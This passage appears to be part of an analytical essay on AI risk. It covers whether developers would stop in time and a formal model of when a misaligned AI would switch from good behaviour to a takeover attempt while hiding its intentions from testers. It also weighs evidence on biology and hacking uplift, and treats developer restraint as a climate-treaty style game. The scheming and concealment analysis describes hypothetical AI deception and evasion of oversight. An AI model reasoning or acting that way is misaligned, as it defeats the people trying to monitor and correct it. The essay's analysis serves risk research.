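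Byrnes and Kulveit also disagreed about whether people would stop in time. Byrnes expected the crucial algorithm to take perhaps a year or two to go from a preschooler's level to superintelligence. He thought this was too little time to solve hard safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping at or before roughly human level. He thought AI might alarm people by becoming good at manipulating them, or a small disaster might already have shown that it was dangerous.

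### Good behaviour that lasts until rebellion pays

Even if skill and the odds of winning both rise smoothly, an AI's behaviour may not. Suppose that a system has goals that conflict with those of its developers, understands its situation and plans ahead. It can go on behaving well, or it can try to seize control. Let the outcome be worth W to the system if the attempt succeeds, F if it fails and B if the system goes on behaving well. With a chance p of success, an attempt pays when

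pW + (1 − p)F > B,

which means when p is above

p\* = (B − F)/(W − F).

If F is 0 and W is 1, the tipping point p\* equals B. A system that values its present position at 0.6 on this scale behaves well as long as its chance of success is below 60%, and tries to take over once it is higher. The danger from this system therefore jumps from zero to 60% when p passes that point, even though its skill rose smoothly and its goals never changed. This would be a true break in the risk curve, and it would not average out across many copies of the system if they all had the same goals and made the same calculation.

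A commenter on Barak's post gave an example in which an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act when that chance reaches 23%. For 22 days its behaviour gives no sign of trouble. A cautious company might try to provoke an early attempt by convincing the AI that its chances are five points better than they are. The AI would then act on day 18, when its true chance was 18%, and the company would probably catch it. But the company doesn't know the AI's threshold. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick produces an attempt with a 94% chance of success.

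This argument assumes that the system has a lasting goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, estimates its chances well and conceals its intentions until the right moment. Collier's complaint about the book applies here too. Such a system is possible, but a claim of near-certain catastrophe needs all of these assumptions to be very likely.

### Weaker systems that try too early

The best reply is that many systems would have reason to act before they were ready. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a model that has different goals gains little by waiting, so B is low and even a poor chance may be worth taking. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and people learn nothing between attempts, the expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p:

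| Chance of success when systems act | Expected failures before the first success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

People would thus get many warnings from impatient systems but almost none from patient ones. People would presumably learn something from each failure, so the true number of warnings could be higher.

Barak considers the patient case very unlikely. A system would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at its other work, and care enough about later models to leave the takeover to them. Many copies would also be running at once, for several companies. If each of a thousand copies had a one in a thousand chance of acting too soon, and they erred independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so.

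Christiano adds that training would work against an AI that concealed its abilities, because developers constantly reward impressive performance. This seems right about abilities, but it helps less with intentions, because a system that works as hard as it can and behaves well for strategic reasons gets the same reward as a sincere one. Christiano accepts that, past some level of ability, AI systems with a wide range of motives would perform well in training to preserve their influence.

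Another commenter described how the warnings could stop. Suppose that misaligned systems above a level H can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level T. Researchers could study the systems they caught below H, but those just below H would be harder to catch, so researchers could not easily tell whether a new method had removed the bad intentions or made the AI better at hiding them. If T were three doublings above H, at 4.7 months each, people would see 14 months of apparently good behaviour before the first serious attempt. If T were instead below H, the first systems able to take over would still be poor at hiding their intentions, and people would have seen their weaker predecessors fail.

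Barak replied that researchers can study scheming in current models, and that he and his colleagues have already observed some tendency towards it. This is good evidence that systems with such tendencies do not always hide them, but it can't show how many hide them successfully.

### What continuity settles

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, and Bensinger accepts that research on present systems is relevant to superintelligence, though he thinks it insufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that it is insufficient, especially if people gain extra time and have AI systems to help. Continuity doesn't settle the question. It makes it likely that researchers will have systems fairly similar to the first dangerous one, provided that developers do not raise capability too far in a single release. How well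 the lessons from those systems carry over depends on why the AI behaved well. They would carry over worst if it behaved well only until it had a chance to do otherwise.

Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Engineers landed astronauts on the moon at the first attempt after practising in conditions close enough to the real thing. However, an AI might deceive its testers by appearing safer than it is, a problem the engineers did not face with the moon.

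Gradual progress therefore weakens the case for near-certain disaster more than it strengthens the case for safety. It makes early failures more likely, but people would still have to act on them. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure may not force them to solve it. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that warnings are of little use to people who don't know how to fix the problem. It cites OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* imploded in 2023 after engineers had warned the company about its design. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the same site, adds that any clear disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, so people might not take it as evidence about a superintelligent one. *Warning shots for AI existential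 risk* lists conditions for a useful warning, including that it come early enough for people to react, and concludes that there may well never be a warning that produces an adequate response.

The contest formula gives a sense of how early that would have to be. An AI might try to take over when its chance of success is 10%, and fail. If its relative strength doubles every 4.7 months and m is 2, its successors will have a 90% chance about 15 months later, so a government that needs a year to respond would finish about three months before then. If m is 4, they will reach 90% in about seven months, before that government has responded.

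## Why a jump in capability may bring little danger

A rise in AI capability makes a harm more likely only if a lack of capability was holding it back, and often something else is. The capability that improved may have nothing to do with the harm. The people who want to cause the harm may not have access to the model, or may lack materials and hands-on skill that no model can supply. Defences may also stop them.

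### Conditions between ability and harm

Suppose N people would like to carry out a certain kind of attack this year. A share a of them can use a particular model, and a share m have the materials and manual skill. The model gets the technical part right with probability s, and defences stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise work. If these conditions are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is

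H = N × a × m × s × (1 − d).

Take 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 10% have the materials and skill, and defences that stop 90% of attacks:

| | Model succeeds 10% of the time | Model succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **1% of attackers have access** | 0.01 attacks a year | 0.09 attacks a year |
| **All attackers have access** | 1 attack a year | 9 attacks a year |

A huge gain in ability adds about 0.08 successful attacks a year, or one every 12 years or so, if access is restricted, and eight a year if access is open. If the developer restricts the better model at first and releases it later, almost all of the danger comes with the release, even though capability doesn't change then.

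Extra capability also adds little danger when the model was already good enough. If s is already 90%, raising it to 100% increases the number of attacks by only a ninth.

The risk curve g holds access, intentions and defences fixed, so these conditions determine its maximum. The curve may be flat only because few attackers can use the model, in which case wider access raises the whole curve.

The conditions are rarely independent. People who lack the knowledge for a biological attack usually also lack a laboratory, and those with a laboratory usually have much of the knowledge, so AI advice may matter most to people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that a state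 laboratory would gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement there could matter more.

### Mathematics

The clearest cases of capability without danger are the mathematical results of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

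None of these results directly harmed anyone. Engineers who simulate air or water use approximations that work whether or not the exact equations can break down. Codebreakers never needed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although people sometimes suggest that one would break encryption because some encryption relies on prime numbers. If an attack worked only when the hypothesis was true, codebreakers could have tried it without a proof. The refutation in October produced a new algorithm, but an algorithm that is faster for sufficiently large problems can still be slower for every problem that anyone wants to solve.

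The skill needed to produce such results is more relevant to harm than the results themselves. A system that can find a new proof about fluids may also be able to find a weakness in a cipher, so the mathematical results were a warning about what similar systems might do in other fields.

### Lattice cryptography

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on certain problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions being hard to solve. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

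The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. A typical example of such growth is n^(log₂ n) steps for a problem of size n. With n at 1,024, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take 2¹⁰²⁴. The improvement is enormous, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far more than anyone could carry out. (These numbers illustrate the kind of growth and are not estimates for Anthropic's algorithm.)

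The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. The attack would also require a large, reliable quantum computer, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one large enough.

The advance therefore barely changed the immediate danger, though it may have reduced the margin of safety. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. A defence with a wide margin can survive several advances without visible harm and then fail at the next.

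Restricted access may do more to limit the danger from some other discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre distinguishes the lattice papers from unpublished findings about cryptography now in use, which led US officials to urge a faster switch that same week. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found, which they believe pose no immediate threat to the public.

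### Virology tests and real laboratories

Biology offers the most careful comparisons between what AI can do on a test and what people can do with its help. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about problems that arise in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 54% by June 2026, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

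Novices do much better on computer-based biology tests when they can use AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a range of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Overall accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and over 17% for those who also had AI. (The study's figure of "4.16 times" is a ratio of odds, while the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5.) On the virology test, novices with AI did better than experts without it. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so novices failed to use some of the models' ability even on tests that involved no lab work.

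In the largest trial so far, much less of the gain carried over to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on harmless versions of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction.

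Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

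Help with one task can be hard to detect in the final result. If only one in ten of the people who could grow cells could also finish the other two tasks, raising success at cell growth from 55% to 69% would raise overall success from about 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

Active Site's trial was much too small for that. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish, so the trial was harder than they had thought. In some ways it was easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials.

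A researcher who co-wrote the study, writing for METR (2026), says that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates, but warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Four new leading models also came out during the trial.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more positive result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour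 about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 28% |
| Insulin precursor, first attempt (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55% | 69% |
| All three core virus tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

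The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, but part of the limit in 2025 was the models' capability. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports, from transcripts of Active Site's trial, that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Better models would add little if tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, but because it isn't, a similar trial with current models might have a different result.

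A recent planning exercise doesn't establish whether a jump in capability brings little danger. The company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either its own model, Beam, or another model, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because the sample was small and had a large outlier, and the exercise included no laboratory work. The data are also compatible with a substantial effect.

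Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that ordinary scientists also find AI less helpful for lab work. In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covers, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. When ideas become easier to produce, the time needed to test them becomes the limit on progress.

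### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Hacking needs no laboratory, so the danger depends more on access and defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

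Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and it is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at this than earlier models. The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

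Anthropic did not release the model to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing, the programme that limited access to a few major technology companies. This kept *a* in the formula above close to zero for attackers while letting some defenders use the model first.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely, and no catastrophe followed. Some sceptics took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since the two models had similar scores. Epoch AI replies that many of those scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from benchmarks that were too easy to separate the models. The version that companies received in April was much better at writing attacks. GPT-5.5's release therefore shows that the world could absorb GPT-5.5, at least for the two months before Epoch AI's analysis, but it is weak evidence about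 what would follow a wide release of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI warns that if these capabilities became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Suppose a company takes 60 days to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and attackers take 50 days to work out how to exploit it. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the company is exposed for 55 days. If AI then cuts their time to half a day, it is exposed for 59.5 days. Each gain makes the attackers ten times as fast, but the second adds little exposure because the company can't be exposed for longer than the 60 days it takes to install the fix.

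AI can also reduce the skill an attack requires. A source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos Preview could find more than earlier models while needing less detailed instructions. If so, a wide release would let more people carry out attacks and raise the success rate of those who already could.

### Open models and the rise in attacks

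Restricting a model delays access to its abilities, but other developers catch up. Some publish their model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which lets anyone download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A developer can't withdraw such a model once people have copied it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. A full-length attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who asked again when another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro,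 occasionally refused a task.

If an open model matches Mythos Preview four to seven months after its April announcement, it will arrive between August and November 2026. In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking, which would put the date in October or November. AISI cautions that its figure is not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a record for open models but remained well behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attempts to use it for hacking.

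The National Cyber Security Centre linked a rise in attacks since September to cheap open models and resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen.

Figures from Japan suggest a larger change. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate in October was more than seven times as high. Officials think many of these breaches involved AI, but some did not, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

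The timing suggests that attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. Open models had probably not caught up with it by September, and the techniques were familiar. Attackers seem to have been using abilities that had existed for months, as access became cheaper and they built tools around the models. The danger rose well after the jump in capability, and that jump may have had little to do with it.

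### A steady share of more flaws

Known software flaws have also surged, with more than 100,000 entering public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, as Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

At a steady share of 1.4%, attackers exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000, so the number exploited about doubles when the total does. If a shortage of time or skill had limited attackers to 700, the share would have fallen to 0.7%. The share held steady, so attackers appear to have kept pace with the growing supply.

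Even so, these figures don't show that harm doubled. A flaw may expose a single obscure product or millions of computers, and attackers may not use some of this year's flaws until later. The count also includes flaws that defenders found and fixed before anyone could exploit them.

Software flaws take longer to fix than to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports may have been recent, and the list may lag behind the repairs. But the months gained by restricting Mythos Preview protect people only from the flaws fixed in that time.

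### Adoption as a brake on harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a sudden advance in a laboratory affects society gradually, leaving time to adapt. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that use them, and both from adoption, which proceeds at the speed of people and institutions. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, regulation and the need for reliability slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

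Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this account. Active Site's novices had access to excellent models but often failed to get good results from them. Attackers took months to increase their use of AI, and ordinary security practices would have stopped most of what they did.

However, copying software can be much faster than adopting it. A hospital that wants to use AI has to train staff, protect patients and satisfy regulators, but a criminal group can download a model in an afternoon and needs it to work only some of the time. Its victims don't need to have adopted AI. Biological attacks would still require physical work, so the argument for slow effects is stronger there.

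Slow adoption can even make hacking more dangerous, because defenders also have to adopt new tools and fixes. If criminals take five months to start using a new ability and their targets take a year to adapt, the targets are exposed for seven months.

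## How the shape of risk affects the incentive to hold back

A developer that limits its own models gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. In return, some harm becomes less likely, which also benefits rivals, even those that don't limit their own models. Whether this is worthwhile for the developer depends on how much risk falls per unit of capability it gives up, which is the slope of the risk curve, g′(c).

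That comparison does not depend on the slope of the capability curve, c′(t). The slope affects how soon developers reach a given level and how long they have to negotiate, but not what they gain by stopping there. Every developer may have a reason to hold back as AI approaches a steep part of the risk curve, even if progress is slow. A sudden advance in pure mathematics gives them no such reason. Economists developed most of the theory of these incentives for climate treaties, in which countries decide whether to cut emissions.

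### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each plan to add one unit of capability to the field, raising the total from 0 to 10. Each can hold back all or part of its unit, but its own payoff falls by 1 per unit held back.

If risk rises gradually, each unit that anyone holds back might make each of the ten developers better off by 0.3. A developer that holds back a full unit loses 1 and gains only 0.3, so none of them does it. But each unit benefits the group by 3 in total, and if all ten held back a full unit, each would end up with 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 instead of 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each developer does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if nobody holds back than if everyone does.

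The benefit of holding back could instead come all at once. In this example, each developer loses 5 unless the group holds back at least 8 units, and they all know this. The danger threshold is at capability level 2. If each developer holds back 0.8 units, they just avoid the loss. A developer that then held back less would gain at most 0.8 and lose 5. Holding back is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing course alone.

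Nobody holding back is also an equilibrium. If no other developer holds back, one developer can supply at most 1 of the 8 units, so its sacrifice would bring no benefit. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that this bad outcome stays stable even when risk and the cost of cooperating both respond to people's behavior, although cooperation can also persist.

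With a known cliff, the developers' main difficulty is trusting one another. A developer is better off holding back 0.8 units if the chance that the others all do their part is above 0.8/5, or 16%. If the nine others decide independently, each must be at least 82% likely to do its part for the combined chance to be that high. A treaty might provide that much confidence. It would help less in the gradual case, where a developer that fully trusted the others to hold back would still prefer not to hold back itself.

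### A cliff in an unknown place

Nobody knows where the danger threshold for AI is, if there is one. Let F(c) be the probability that it lies at or below capability level c. If crossing it always leads to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe at level c is F(c). When people are unsure where the threshold is, F rises gradually, so an abrupt threshold at an unknown level gives them the same incentives as a risk that grows gradually with capability.

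Suppose the ten developers think they need to hold back somewhere between 6 and 10 units in total, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by a quarter. That reduction is worth 5/4 = 1.25 to each developer, more than the 1 a developer gives up by holding back the unit. If the other nine hold back fully, the tenth will too, so they can keep cooperating.

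If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 0 to 10 units, each unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth. This is worth 5/10 = 0.5 to each developer, so none of them holds back. The group would gain 5 from every unit, so the developers are again in a prisoners' dilemma, but this time it ends in certain catastrophe. Cooperation collapses because the range is wider, even though this threshold takes fewer units to meet on average (5 instead of 8).

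The rule for an evenly spread threshold is that holding back can be an equilibrium only if

loss ÷ width of uncertainty > cost of holding back one unit.

In the example, the range has to be narrower than 5, but a larger loss allows a wider one. If each developer lost 15 in a catastrophe instead of 5, even the range from 0 to 10 would be narrow enough, because 15/10 is more than 1. People who expect a catastrophe to kill everyone should therefore be willing to hold back under much more uncertainty than people who expect a damaging accident.

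The same reasoning applies when the risk curve is continuous and known, so the incentive to hold back does not require a break in the curve. On the S-curve from earlier, with a final loss of 5 and steepness k, the steepest slope is 5k/4. That slope exceeds 1 when k is above 0.8, so risk climbs from 10% to 90% of its final level within about 5.5 units of capability.

Even when self-interest gives developers a reason to hold back, they may hold back less than would be best for the group. Suppose their beliefs about the threshold follow a bell curve centred on 7 units, with a standard deviation of 1. Acting separately, they could sustain about 8.2 units of restraint, which leaves a 12% chance of catastrophe. Past that point, a developer loses more from another unit of restraint than it gains from the reduction in its own risk. The group would do best with about 9.4 units, which leaves a chance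 of less than 1%.

### Barrett's theory of treaties

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) sets out the general argument as it applies to climate change. In its model, each country chooses how far to cut emissions, at a cost that rises with the square of its cuts, and all countries suffer a large loss if the total falls short of a threshold. When the threshold is known and the loss is large, a treaty only has to coordinate countries on an outcome that each already prefers. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement. Uncertainty about the threshold usually destroys the agreement, whereas uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly matters because countries can use its expected value.

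In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together reach a threshold of 600 units of cuts to avoid catastrophe. Doing so is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but a single country has its own reason to do its part only if the loss is at least 421. By Barrett's payoff formula, the single-country figure rises to 590 if the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, and to 10,950 if it could be anywhere from 450 to 750. Barrett's table gives higher figures, 8,703 and 13,323, which don't seem to follow from asking whether one country would gain by making smaller cuts. Over the same increase in uncertainty, the loss that makes eliminating the risk worthwhile for the group rises only from 50 to 153. Wide uncertainty therefore weakens each country's reason to do its share far more than it weakens the case for acting together.

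### Experiments with poker chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

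When the students knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, 18 of 20 groups succeeded. In half of those groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and this uncertainty did not make them less likely to avoid it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss. These groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80.

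In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the researchers then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down, keeping the average threshold at 150 and varying the width of the range. An expensive chip had a net cost of €0.95, because its buyer got €0.05 back. The rule therefore predicts that cooperation can survive when €15 divided by the width is above €0.95, which means a width below 15.8 chips.

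| Threshold | Loss divided by width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | no uncertainty | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break comes between widths of 10 and 20, as the rule predicts. In the second row, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups rather than new evidence. The players were all students who played for real only once, with small sums at stake, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how governments or companies would behave.

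An uncertain threshold may still give people more reason to hold back than no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups bought an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. In theory, selfish players would have bought none in the first two cases. Fear of an uncertain catastrophe made people do more, but not nearly enough to prevent it.

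### Risk curves of different shapes

Many risk curves lie between a cliff and an even slope. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) worked out the equilibrium for a game in which players pay part of their money to reduce the chance that everyone loses the rest. The result depends on the slope of the risk curve compared with the number of players. If risk falls in a straight line from certainty to zero as payments rise, the group does best when everyone pays half. But in equilibrium each of d players pays only 1/(d + 1) of their money, which is a third with two players and 9% with ten.

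A steeper risk curve strengthens the incentive to hold back. In an example with five players and an S-shaped curve, doubling the steepness raised the equilibrium payment from 44% of each player's money to 63%. If the curve is steep enough, any number of players can sustain payments close to the threshold.

In a later experiment, *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk* (Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke, 2017) compared three shapes of risk, testing each on 11 groups of six people. Each person had €40 and ten rounds in which to pay into a common fund. Under all three shapes, a group total of €120 removed the risk.

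| Chance of losing the remaining money | Average paid by a group | Groups that reached €120 | Average final payout per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for any total below €120 | €119.8 | 7 | €12.4 |
| 90% up to €80, then falling steadily to zero | €111.6 | 1 | €17.4 |
| Falling steadily from 90% at €0 | €87.3 | 0 | €16.8 |

The cliff produced the most restraint but the lowest payouts, because four groups narrowly missed the target and lost everything. The payouts don't fairly compare the players' skill, since a group that paid €110 faced a 90% risk in the first version and a much smaller one in the others. But they show that the sharp jump in risk that encourages restraint also makes a small shortfall very damaging, which is a drawback for anyone who can't control the total exactly.

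### The reward for leading

In the climate games, a player that doesn't contribute only saves money. An AI developer that doesn't hold back may also take customers, researchers or military advantage from those that do. In the ten-developer example, suppose this lead is worth an extra w per unit, so a developer gives up 1 + w for each unit it holds back. Cooperation can withstand a much larger w when developers know where the threshold is. If the threshold is somewhere between 6 and 10, cooperation fails once w exceeds 0.25. If it is known to be at 8, a developer that broke away would gain 0.8 × (1 + w) and lose 5, so cooperation can survive until w exceeds 5.25.

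*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the harm from a catastrophe is small compared with the reward for winning, both race, especially if they are nearly level. When the harm is great enough, both pause. In between, they play a trust game, in which each will pause if it expects the other to. In another case, which the symmetrical climate games leave out, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

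*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument, concluding that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. This could happen if a developer expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. The expected loss is then the same whether the developer races or waits, so only the prize affects its decision. If the developer expected the rival to stop when it did, waiting would reduce the expected loss, and a larger potential catastrophe would be a stronger reason to wait.

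*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe and respond to each other over time. Danger depends on how far the leading firm is past a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety. If the hazard is low, both race. If it is high, the only equilibrium is for both to keep pace, and in between, either is possible. For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Keeping pace then lowers each firm's profit growth by about 5 percentage points, so both prefer to keep pace if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year. A firm that races alone grows even faster until its rival catches up, and it is more tempted to do so if it can hide its progress for a while.

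The hazard in this model can jump at the safety threshold or increase gradually. A gradual increase can also support pacing if the overall hazard is high enough. A firm also gives up less by holding back here than in the ten-developer example, because it can use the capability later, once safety research catches up.

### Few developers and different beliefs

Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, which should make cooperation easier. In the version of Barrett's model without a catastrophe, a treaty among up to three countries can achieve as much as full cooperation. A developer also needs less confidence in its rivals when there are fewer of them. If it gives up 0.8 by doing its share of the restraint and stands to lose 5, it needs to be 82% sure that each of nine rivals will do the same, but only 16% sure if it has a single rival. On the other hand, a group of ten developers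 could provide a required total of 8 units of restraint even if two of them did nothing. If danger depends on the most advanced model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one developer that carries on can undo the restraint of all the others.

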